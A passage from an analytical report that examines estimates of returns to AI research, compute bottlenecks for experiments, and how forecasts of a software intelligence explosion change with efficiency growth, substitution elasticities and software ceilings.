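| Add post-training methods | about 1.45 | 1.4 | Judgement |
| Hold training compute at 10^18 operations | about 0.5 | 0.49 | Small language models, extrapolated |
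| Use a fixed target in vision | 0.56 | 0.54 | Two estimates with overlapping uncertainty |

An increase of less than 5% would raise r above one, so either upward correction is more than enough, but the evidence for both is poor. The conversion into copies, which has the largest effect, rests on comparisons with board games and human workers, and the post-training correction has no derivation.

The downward corrections have somewhat better support. The argument about the compute needed to run models follows from a well-studied scaling law, but it ignores capability, so it gives a low estimate of m. Only the correction for training scale comes from controlled experiments on language models, and its size depends on setting that scale at 10^18 operations, which is far too small for a leading AI company. At a realistic scale, the same experiments give no clear reason to halve r.

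An analyst also should not multiply all five factors together. The conversion into copies already includes the savings in compute needed to run a model. The last two corrections are both meant to remove gains that came from growing hardware, so they may correct for the same effect, and applying both would reduce r by a factor of more than three.

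## Could scarce compute for experiments matter more than the efficiency error?

The simple loop leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Many ideas for better software fail, and researchers usually find out which ones work by training models and comparing the results. That takes chips, and if hardware is fixed, the supply of chips doesn't grow with the workforce.

Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Computing budgets have also grown fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Not all of that went to research, but past efficiency gains came while computing power was growing,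 and an explosion on fixed hardware would not have that growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions this possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model, so its 56% chance that r exceeds one assumes there is always enough computing power for experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

How much scarce compute matters depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a cost-conscious buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

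Suppose the price of computing power halves while researchers' pay stays the same. If σ is 1, a company buys twice as much computing power per researcher, so it still spends the same share of its budget on each. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much per researcher, and if σ is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as much. If σ is 0, it buys no more per researcher, just as a haulage firm wouldn't buy a second lorry for each driver because lorries got cheaper. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

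### The Cobb-Douglas correction

The middle case, where σ equals one, is called Cobb-Douglas. Research input is then

E = K^w L^(1−w)

K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour (human or automated), and w is the weight on computing power. On fixed hardware K stays constant while L rises in proportion to software efficiency A. Putting this into the law of motion gives a growth rate proportional to A^((1−w)λ − β), so progress accelerates only if

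(1 − w) × λ/β > 1

Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's spending to estimate the weight at about two thirds, so they divide every estimate of r by three. Their company-based estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and their central estimates from paper counts fall from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. All three are now below one, and only the top of the 90% interval for language models, which falls from 3.21 to 1.07, stays above it.

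Without this correction, the company-based estimate was within 5% of one. With the correction, and with research input growing at 1.15 a year (the weighted average of growth in OpenAI's staff and computing power), the break-even rate is

1.15 / 0.33 ≈ 3.5 a year

which means 33-fold growth every year, or a doubling every 2.4 months. Most central estimates fall far short of that. The benchmark index's 6-fold growth gives a corrected r of 0.51, and Ho's best guess of 10-fold gives 0.66. Only Scher's weighted average for catch-up progress, 57-fold, is high enough, and Scher's median of 16-fold is not.

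The break-even rate lies inside some of the wider ranges. If the logarithm of the growth rate is normally distributed with Ho's 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, the chance that efficiency grows faster than 33-fold a year is about 17%. For the older language model data, with the widened interval of 1.5- to 64-fold, the chance that r exceeds one drops from about 40% to about 2%.

The weight hardly mattered before the correction, but now it matters a great deal. Ho and Whitfill's lower figure of 59% gives a break-even rate of 15-fold a year, and their higher figure of 75% gives about 116-fold. Both percentages come from budget shares. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these shares reflect what companies believe about the value of each input, which may be wrong.

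### Evidence from four AI companies

Cobb-Douglas is an assumption, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They collected yearly figures on staff, pay, computing power and chip rental prices for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, in each case up to 2024. If companies keep the cost of research as low as they can, then

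log(compute per employee) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

and the slope of a fitted line is an estimate of σ. It came out at 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data.

In a second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu measure experiments relative to the size of the largest AI models. An experiment that was informative in 2016 might reveal little about an AI model thousands of times larger, so they divide research compute by training compute to get the number of experiments a company could run near the frontier. This adds training compute to the equation as a second explanatory variable. The estimate of σ becomes −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve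 nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because one uses the price of computing power and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when compute and labor are substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share of the budget on an input that is becoming more expensive relative to labor suggests that the two are complements.

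Sampling error doesn't explain the gap. Subtracting two standard errors from the first estimate gives about 1.3, and adding two to the second gives about 0.7, so the first stays above one and the second below it.

The data are weak for both versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that fraction would not bias either estimate, but a fraction that changed over time could. The problem is worse for the second version. Its number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption, and training compute appears on both sides of its equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

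There is also reason to distrust the first version. If it were correct, adding training compute should have left the slope unchanged, but the slope collapsed. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, and in a 2026 paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and others, they called the findings inconclusive.

### Why strong complementarity stops the loop

If σ is below one, no value of r produces an explosion on fixed experiment compute. The general formula for research input is

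E = [wK^ρ + (1−w)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the workforce grows, and research input approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ) × K. Near this ceiling, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), which falls as efficiency rises. The duplication parameter λ no longer affects whether growth speeds up or slows down, so r = λ/β no longer determines whether an explosion occurs. An explosion would need β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause one without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

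Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceiling for several elasticities, giving computing power and labour equal weight today. The middle column gives the results of the same formula for a workforce 1,000 times as large.

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
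| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |

These ceilings are sensitive to the weight on computing power. At an elasticity of 0.83, raising that weight from one half to two thirds lowers the highest possible pace from 32 times today's to about 8 times.

The elasticity, σ, also determines how the Cobb-Douglas correction changes during an explosion. If labour starts with a weight of one third and then increases a thousandfold, its weight stays at one third when σ is 1, rises to 0.97 at Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58, and falls to about 0.025 when σ is 0.7. The effective r is the original r multiplied by this weight, so it is nearly 40 times as large when σ is 2.58 as when σ is 0.7. By comparison, the central estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about nine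 on a logarithmic scale.

### Better software makes experiments cheaper

Forethought replies that computing power matters only because researchers need it to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then double, so the combined research input doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again λ/β > 1.

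This removes the ceiling, but it doesn't simply restore the old estimate of r. If better software makes experiments cheaper in the future, it also did so in the past, and past research input grew faster than a count of staff and chips suggests. With efficiency growing at 1.1 a year and a weight of 0.67 on experiments, input growth rises from 1.15 to

1.15 + 0.67 × 1.1 ≈ 1.89

and r falls from 0.96 to 0.58. For r to reach one, the efficiency growth rate g_A has to exceed 1.15 + 0.67g_A, which again requires 33-fold growth a year. In the Cobb-Douglas case the reply therefore leaves the break-even rate exactly where it was, because past progress already included the benefit of cheaper experiments. If labour and experiments are complements, the reply makes more difference, since an explosion that was impossible becomes possible at the same demanding rate.

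Estimates from paper counts could avoid this adjustment only if the number of papers grew as fast as the full research input, including the extra experiments that better software allowed. In that case, r for language models would go back to 1.89.

### Experiments near the frontier

The reply fails if useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs. Better software lets a company get more out of each experiment, but also more out of its largest model, so the gap between them does not shrink. Chan and colleagues accept that efficiency gains alone would not solve the problem in that case, but they think it is unclear whether experiments need to grow with training runs.

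A company could also hold its best model at a fixed level of ability for a while and focus on reducing the compute it needs. Its experiments would then need less compute too, and its AI workforce would grow without becoming more capable.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence on how big experiments have been. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used in the research that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more computation than training GPT-2 took, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

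Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to transformers helps mainly at large scale. Yet the transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, which had about 1% of the capacity of eight H100s. So at least one idea that helps mainly at large scale could be found without a large experiment.

Barnett's totals leave out later tests of whether an idea works on larger models, as well as failed experiments and unpublished work at leading companies. Josephson concludes that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. The transformer fits the claim about validating improvements better than the claim about finding them.

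The trend in Barnett's data is less favourable to an explosion than the levels are. Among improvements whose experiments used a significant amount of computation, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The computation used to train notable models grew faster, roughly 4-fold a year, so the experiments became smaller relative to those training runs. But they became larger in absolute terms even while software was improving, and fixed hardware could not support that for long. Researchers may have used more computation just because they had it, so the growth doesn't prove that they needed it.

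Forethought also points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. Software progress should have slowed if these experiments were the main constraint, but it has not. However, the relevant number may be how many experiments each leading company can run, which would have stayed constant if experiment budgets grew as fast as training runs. Even then, progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find, unless labour was the scarcer input. In that case, automated researchers would speed up progress at first, until they needed more experiments than companies could run.

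### Learning from small experiments

Researchers can also try to learn more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if an experiment at one thousandth of frontier scale is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A one-off gain like this raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. To remove it, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, roughly doubling the number of useful experiments each time their own number doubled.

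It is unclear how long they could keep that up. Developers already use scaling laws to predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, but small errors grow over long extrapolations.

Researchers with fixed hardware might also look for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers have found methods that favour large scale partly because they expected more computing power every year. Without that expectation, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as academic groups already do. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve without new chips.

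### Elasticities from the rest of the economy

The case that research labour and compute are complements rests partly on evidence from other industries. Forethought discusses an Epoch AI argument that uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Applied to AI research with equal weights on labour and compute, that figure would limit progress to about six times today's pace. The wider range of economic estimates Forethought considers would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times.

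Such estimates may not transfer to automated AI research, because they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also tend to describe the short run, before firms have reorganised production around the input that has become plentiful, and over longer periods economies look closer to Cobb-Douglas. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks, though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

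Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers rather than employing smarter ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median guess was six times, so better human researchers alone would be enough to reach the manufacturing-based limit. This suggests that the limit is too low, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

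Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, and it argues that a value in this range would make little difference early in an explosion. The table above suggests a larger effect. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace is 10 times today's if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if σ is 1. Forethought's simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* hold experiment compute constant and include their own reduction to account for this.

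AI companies could measure the elasticity much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI systems as the labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would barely help but doubling both would help a lot, the two are strong complements.

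## How much do forecasts of runaway progress change with the efficiency estimate?

Forecasters have used r to predict how fast AI would improve once it takes over AI research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 on past trends and at about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing. They call an explosion on fixed hardware "at least decently likely", although their range for that case extends as far below 1 as above it in proportional terms.

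*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, August 2025) gives about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating, at least initially, after full automation. It also gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen in one year, about 40% that three years happen in four months, and about 20% that ten years happen in one year. A year of progress is measured at the recent overall pace, which includes both hardware and software, although the forecast holds hardware fixed. The figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

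The two 60% estimates are for different outcomes. An error in r directly changes the chance that progress accelerates, but it has less effect on the chance that three years of progress happen in a shorter time.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of r for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Step | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | none | 1.4 | Data on efficiency and numbers of authors |
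| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Judgement between rough estimates of 1.7 and 2.5 |
| Methods applied after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times, but a judgement that their ratio is the right correction |
| Researchers use up easy ideas before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | A guess about the limits of software, combined with an efficiency trend |

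Only the starting value and the two doubling times behind the 9/16 are direct measurements of software progress.

Together, the five adjustments lower r by 14%, because the increases nearly offset the reductions. Several of the adjustments could each be wrong by more than that, so the small net change is not evidence of accuracy.

The 9/16 step replaces the 9-month doubling time used for the starting value of 1.4 with OpenAI's 16 months. The forecast for advanced AI therefore depends on how quickly the compute needed to train a system that matched the best image classifier of 2012 fell between 2012 and 2019.

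OpenAI's figure has no published interval. If it is as uncertain as the 9-month estimate, which has an interval of 4 to 25 months, efficiency growth alone would account for just over half the variance in Davidson and Houlden's final range for r (0.4 to 3.6). That leaves fairly little room for errors in the number of researchers and in four other adjustments, so the range is probably too narrow.

The last step also uses an efficiency trend. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten tenfold improvements away from its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches them. If r starts at 1.7, it falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. They expect about three such improvements by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5.

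### The chance that progress accelerates

The range from 0.4 to 3.6 is log-uniform, meaning that every value on a logarithmic scale is equally likely. Its ends lie a factor of three below and above the median. If the median is m, the chance that r exceeds one is

ln(3m) / ln 9

for any median between one third and three. With m at 1.2, this gives 58%, which the authors round to 60%. The other probabilities in the table, and the timetables further on, are this report's own arithmetic and not results from the authors' simulation.

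| Change to the forecast | Median r | Chance that r exceeds one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| Leave out the 9/16 step | 2.1 | 84% |
| Halve efficiency growth | 0.6 | 27% |
| Double efficiency growth | 2.4 | 90% |
| Start from language model papers (r = 1.89) | 1.6 | 72% |
| Start from OpenAI's staff and compute (r = 0.96) | 0.82 | 41% |
| Cut r by two thirds, not a quarter, for fixed experiment compute | 0.53 | 21% |

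Estimates of efficiency growth can easily differ by a factor of two. The scaling-law estimate for language models and Ho's judgement for early 2026 differ by a factor of 2.3 on a logarithmic scale. Using a different published estimate can therefore change the conclusion from "progress will probably accelerate" to "it probably won't" or "it almost certainly will".

The last row of the table shows that the correction for limited experiment compute has about as much influence as efficiency. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter because compute for experiments stops growing, partly on the grounds that researchers were never able to run more experiments at the scale of the largest models. Ho and Whitfill's correction for the same problem reduces r by two thirds. Using the larger correction lowers the chance of acceleration slightly more than halving efficiency growth does.

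The rows for halved and doubled growth also overstate the effect somewhat, because they scale the final value of r without recalculating the last adjustment. If software improves twice as fast, it also covers twice as much of the distance to its limits before 2030. Recalculating the adjustment for doubled growth gives a median r of 1.36 and a 64% chance of acceleration, instead of 2.4 and 90%. With growth halved, the median is 0.72 and the chance is 35%. The forecast therefore changes less with the growth estimate, but only if software has a limit about ten orders of magnitude away and r falls in a straight line towards it. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption about how r falls could easily be very wrong in either direction.

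The 58% figure also depends on the width of the range. With the median still at 1.2, a range extending a factor of ten in either direction would give 54%, and one extending a factor of 1.5 in either direction would give 72%. The 58% mostly reflects a best guess a little above one and great uncertainty about it.

### A burst or sustained acceleration

To turn r into a timetable, the model calculates each doubling time from the one before:

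next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

This is the rule from the first section with λ replaced by p, which is λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research. The median of p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The authors assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months. In the median case, full automation makes progress 8 times as fast, so the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days.

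The table shows the rule's results assuming no limit on how good software can become. The three values of r are the paper's median, half that median and twice that median.

| r | Ten doublings | 24 doublings | The 24th doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.3 months | 3.1 months | 17 hours |
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 6.2 months | 5 days |
| 0.6 | 7.6 months | 68 months | 9 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. That takes less than eight months in every row, against 30 months at the recent pace, so a large burst of progress follows full automation even if r is well below one. The 24 doublings correspond to three years of overall progress. The authors attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress alone, at 3 months per doubling. The time for 24 doublings depends far more on r, ranging from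 about three months to more than five and a half years.

With r at 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. After 15 doublings, about 18 months in, software is about 33,000 times better but is improving no faster than it did before automation. Someone who watched only the first few months could easily miss the slowdown and might well call it an explosion, because progress would still be several times faster than before. The fifth doubling, for example, would take only about 20 days.

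The claim about three years of progress in one year also doesn't require r to be above one. With an eightfold initial speed-up, 24 doublings fit into a year as long as r is at least about 0.9. If r is exactly one, progress never accelerates after the initial jump, and the 24 doublings take nine months. The paper's distribution for the speed-up is also log-uniform, from 2 to 32. If r were one and software had no limit, any speed-up above 6 would be enough, and the chance of that is 60%. The headline chance of three years in one could therefore come entirely from the initial speed-up, with only enough feedback to keep the pace steady.

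That speed-up is based more on opinion than on measurement. In one survey, five AI researchers' estimates of the speed-up in software progress averaged tenfold when they were asked directly, and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of it separately. Davidson and Houlden get 15-fold from a simple growth model but choose eightfold to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems may find the easiest improvements before full automation.

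### What the ceiling does

Without a ceiling on software, the rule absurdly predicts infinitely many doublings within 11 months at r = 1.2 and within a little over 3 months at r = 2.4. Before reaching that point, it predicts doublings that take hours, but a doubling in 17 hours is hard to reconcile with training runs that last weeks or months. Ord argues that growth of this kind must end once developers cannot make each cycle of the feedback loop any shorter.

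Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling on software 6 to 16 years' worth of overall progress above the first fully automated research systems, with a median of 11. As software improves, r falls in proportion to the share of that distance covered, so an r that starts at 1.2 drops below one after a sixth of the distance.

The ceiling has a large effect on the median forecast. Under the paper's assumptions, one year of overall progress equals eight software doublings, so the median ceiling is 88 doublings away. With that ceiling, 24 doublings take about seven months instead of six. But the first year contains only about 35 doublings, or between four and five years of overall progress, whereas the rule without a ceiling gives infinitely many doublings within that year. In the paper's central case, the initial jump from automation makes progress 8 times as fast. The feedback loop then raises the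 pace by only a third, to a peak of nearly 11 times after about 15 doublings, before it weakens.

This makes the forecast of ten years of progress in one year the most fragile of the headline claims. It requires 80 doublings, so r has to start high, and the ceiling has to be far enough away for r to stay high. One variant in the paper models AI's contribution as growing gradually before full automation, and so drops the final reduction of 0.5 in r. The median r rises from 1.2 to 1.7, and the median ceiling moves from 11 to 14 years. The chance of three years in one rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years in one nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%. The variant also changes the starting speed, so r doesn't account for all of the increase.

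Another variant accounts for retraining time. Each time the pace of progress doubles, developers must also halve the length of a training run, which takes one extra doubling of software in the model. When progress slows, they need fewer software gains to speed up training, which softens the slowdown. The 24 doublings then take 3.5 months at r = 2.4 and 46 months at r = 0.6, so the gap between high and low values of r narrows. The simulated probabilities stay within about two percentage points of the originals. However, the variant assumes that developers can keep halving the length of training runs, which Ord doubts.

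### The efficiency rate also sets the starting speed

In the timetables above, r varies while the first doubling stays at 11 days, but an error in efficiency growth would change both. Davidson and Houlden start with a doubling time of 8 or 9 months for training efficiency and shorten it to 6 to include post-training methods. They then halve it to get their recent doubling time of 3 months, because they count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of useful labour. Eth and Davidson also arrive at 6 months, by taking the midpoint between 8 months for training language models and about 4 months for running them, although the second figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

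Eth and Davidson would have reached very different answers using other kinds of AI. OpenAI's rougher analyses found efficiency doubling times of 4 and 6 months for translation, 4 months for the board game Go, and 25 days for the video game Dota. Eth and Davidson give language models the most weight because fully automated research systems will probably be built on them. But the starting value of r in the later forecast comes from computer vision, so the two inputs that depend on efficiency are based on different technologies.

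If efficiency growth is half as fast as estimated, the first doubling takes 0.75 months, r is 0.6, and ten doublings take 15 months. If it is twice as fast, the first doubling takes 0.19 months, r is 2.4, and ten doublings take about five weeks. The early burst is therefore more sensitive to errors in efficiency than the earlier table suggests. The longest time for ten doublings is 3.3 times the shortest when only r changes, and 13 times the shortest when the starting speed changes too.

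Forecasts in "years of progress" hide some of this sensitivity, because slower software growth also lowers the number of doublings they require. If software has been doubling every 6 months instead of every 3, three years of overall progress equals 12 software doublings instead of 24, provided software still accounts for half of all progress. Those 12 doublings would take about 22 months in the slow case. The forecast of three years of progress in one year therefore fails, but by much less than if the target had stayed at 24 doublings, which would take more than 11 years.

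The two uses of the efficiency rate are also inconsistent. The 9/16 factor lowers r because some past gains depended on ever larger hardware, but the 3-month doubling time still includes those gains. If they would vanish on fixed hardware, the starting pace should arguably be slower too. Slowing it by the same factor would lengthen the doubling time from 3 months to 5.3 and every timetable by 78%. With the median ceiling, three years of progress would then take about 13 months, just over the one-year mark.

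Chan and 21 coauthors, including Davidson and Eth, made a newer forecast in September 2026. They estimate that if r stays at 1.2 to 1.9 and nothing else holds progress back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Unlike Davidson and Houlden, they assume no initial jump, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take 17 months.

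The time in this forecast is proportional to the efficiency doubling time. If efficiency doubles every 8 months, the tenfold increase takes 30 months. The forecast's doubling time of 4.5 months comes from the benchmark index and implies growth of about 6-fold a year, but the estimate of r for language models is based on assumed growth of 3-fold a year. Using the slower rate for both would delay the acceleration, while using the faster rate for both would raise r and make the acceleration happen sooner.

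The value of r within Chan and colleagues' own range matters about as much. With λ at their average of 1.4, the tenfold increase takes about 27 months at r = 1.2 and 11 months at r = 1.9. It never happens if r is 1 or below, and their 90% intervals extend below 1 for two of the three fields they average. If λ were 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden prefer, and r were unchanged, the increase would take about three years.

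### Precision and evidence

One reader of Davidson and Houlden's forecast objected that it was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs could support. For example, one estimate behind the ceiling was that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient than it is for people, and the reader saw nothing in the paper to rule out 3,000 or 3 million. The reader worried more that growth equations and a Monte Carlo simulation would lead people to overestimate how much anyone knows.

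The author replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input in several ways. Writing the assumptions as equations lets others change them and see how the results change. But the author conceded that the uncertainty about the ceiling was wider than the simulation allowed, added more warnings, and removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper's forecast. The paper had already advised readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

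The simulation shows which assumptions drive which conclusions, and anyone can rerun it with different inputs. The same discussion prompted one such test, in which the author raised the highest possible gain beyond human learning from 10 to 16 factors of ten. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points. But a simulation can't make its inputs more reliable, and its probabilities describe the authors' uncertainty only if the input ranges do.

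In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill raise a more basic objection to the growth equation as well as its inputs. Like Chan and colleagues, they worry that forecasters apply the equation to growth far faster than any it was built to describe. The equation also sets no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make almost any amount of progress in five minutes. Wider ranges for r would not correct either problem, because every run of the simulation uses the same equation.

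## How likely is runaway progress when every uncertainty is included?

That growth equation also includes only the number of researchers, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Taken literally, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model in which AI systems can do some research tasks but not others, and extra copies don't help with the tasks they can't do.

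Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with random draws for six uncertain inputs, and 49% of the runs produced an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's estimate is higher, at 60%, but it starts from full automation of AI research, which Tadepalli's model never reaches.

### Research as a set of tasks

In the model, AI research consists of many tasks, which are done by a fixed number of people and by AI systems running on a fixed stock of computing power. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency, ν, is the research output of one unit of computing power on those tasks. This is close to what earlier sections call runtime efficiency, but it also includes quality. If a new system writes better code with the same computing power, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, assuming that quality and computing power are interchangeable within a single task.

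A research project needs all its tasks done, and extra work on one does little to make up for a shortage of work on another. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, whereas in an earlier section it described the trade between experiments and labour. Tadepalli keeps σ below one, so tasks are complements.

Let L be human labour and X the labour that AI supplies, in units of one researcher. If people do only the tasks that AI can't, research output is

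E = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When AI can do so many tasks that little of its labour goes to each, people also help with automated tasks, and output is L + X. The table shows the results of these formulas when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Output is 1 when people work alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
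|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 960 | 134,000 |

When half the tasks are automated, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human supply raises output by only about a third. When AI labour is 10 times the human supply, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% hardly raises output, because there aren't enough automated researchers to do the extra tasks.

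### Why the smaller return decides

Research output has two ceilings. It can't exceed the total supply of labour, L + X, and it can't exceed what people can support on the tasks that only they can do:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

To see how these ceilings move, Tadepalli ties both capability and efficiency to a general level of AI technology, A:

1 − α = A^(−μ) and ν = cA^η

Each 1% rise in A lowers the human-only share of tasks by μ percent and raises efficiency by η percent. The constant c sets the units. Technology follows the law of motion from the first section, with duplication parameter λ and difficulty parameter β.

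As technology advances, the labour ceiling eventually rises in proportion to A^η and the human bottleneck in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research output can't outgrow either one, so in the long run it follows the slower of the two. Putting each into the law of motion gives two conditions for lasting acceleration:

r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency return, r_E, is the returns parameter applied to runtime efficiency. The capability return, r_C, is the number of times the human bottleneck ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

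Neither r_E nor r_C can make up for a shortfall in the other. If only r_E exceeds one, AI becomes extremely efficient at automated tasks, but the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, which economists call the Baumol effect. If only r_C exceeds one, AI can do ever more kinds of work, but its workforce grows too slowly to cover them all.

An explosion can happen here without full automation. The share of tasks that only humans can do never reaches zero, but it can shrink fast enough to keep progress accelerating. This is useful because researchers can already measure how quickly AI is taking over tasks, whereas full automation hasn't happened yet.

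### From task lengths to capability

If past growth was steady, both returns are ratios of growth rates. For efficiency, the ratio is g_ν/g_E, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. With Tadepalli's pooled efficiency rate of 0.92 and staff growth of 0.86, this ratio is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but it released only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

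Tadepalli converts horizons into a share of tasks by assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The human-only share is then the fraction of working hours spent on longer tasks. How fast that fraction shrinks depends on how common long tasks are. Tadepalli assumes that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length removes the same proportion of the remaining hours. That proportion depends on a parameter k, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.31 from 96 tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Each doubling of the horizon then automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work still left to people.

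Part of the growth in horizons came from larger training runs, which fixed hardware would rule out. Tadepalli attributes a share s, about 46%, to software. With g_h for the growth rate of horizons, the capability return is

r_C = k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_E)

and its central value is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research would shrink the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raise the human bottleneck about 11-fold, when a doubling would be enough.

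### The simulation

The table lists the six inputs. The last column gives the share of the uncertainty about an explosion that would disappear if researchers learned that input exactly and nothing else.

| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Research staff growth per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Distribution of long tasks, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
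| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
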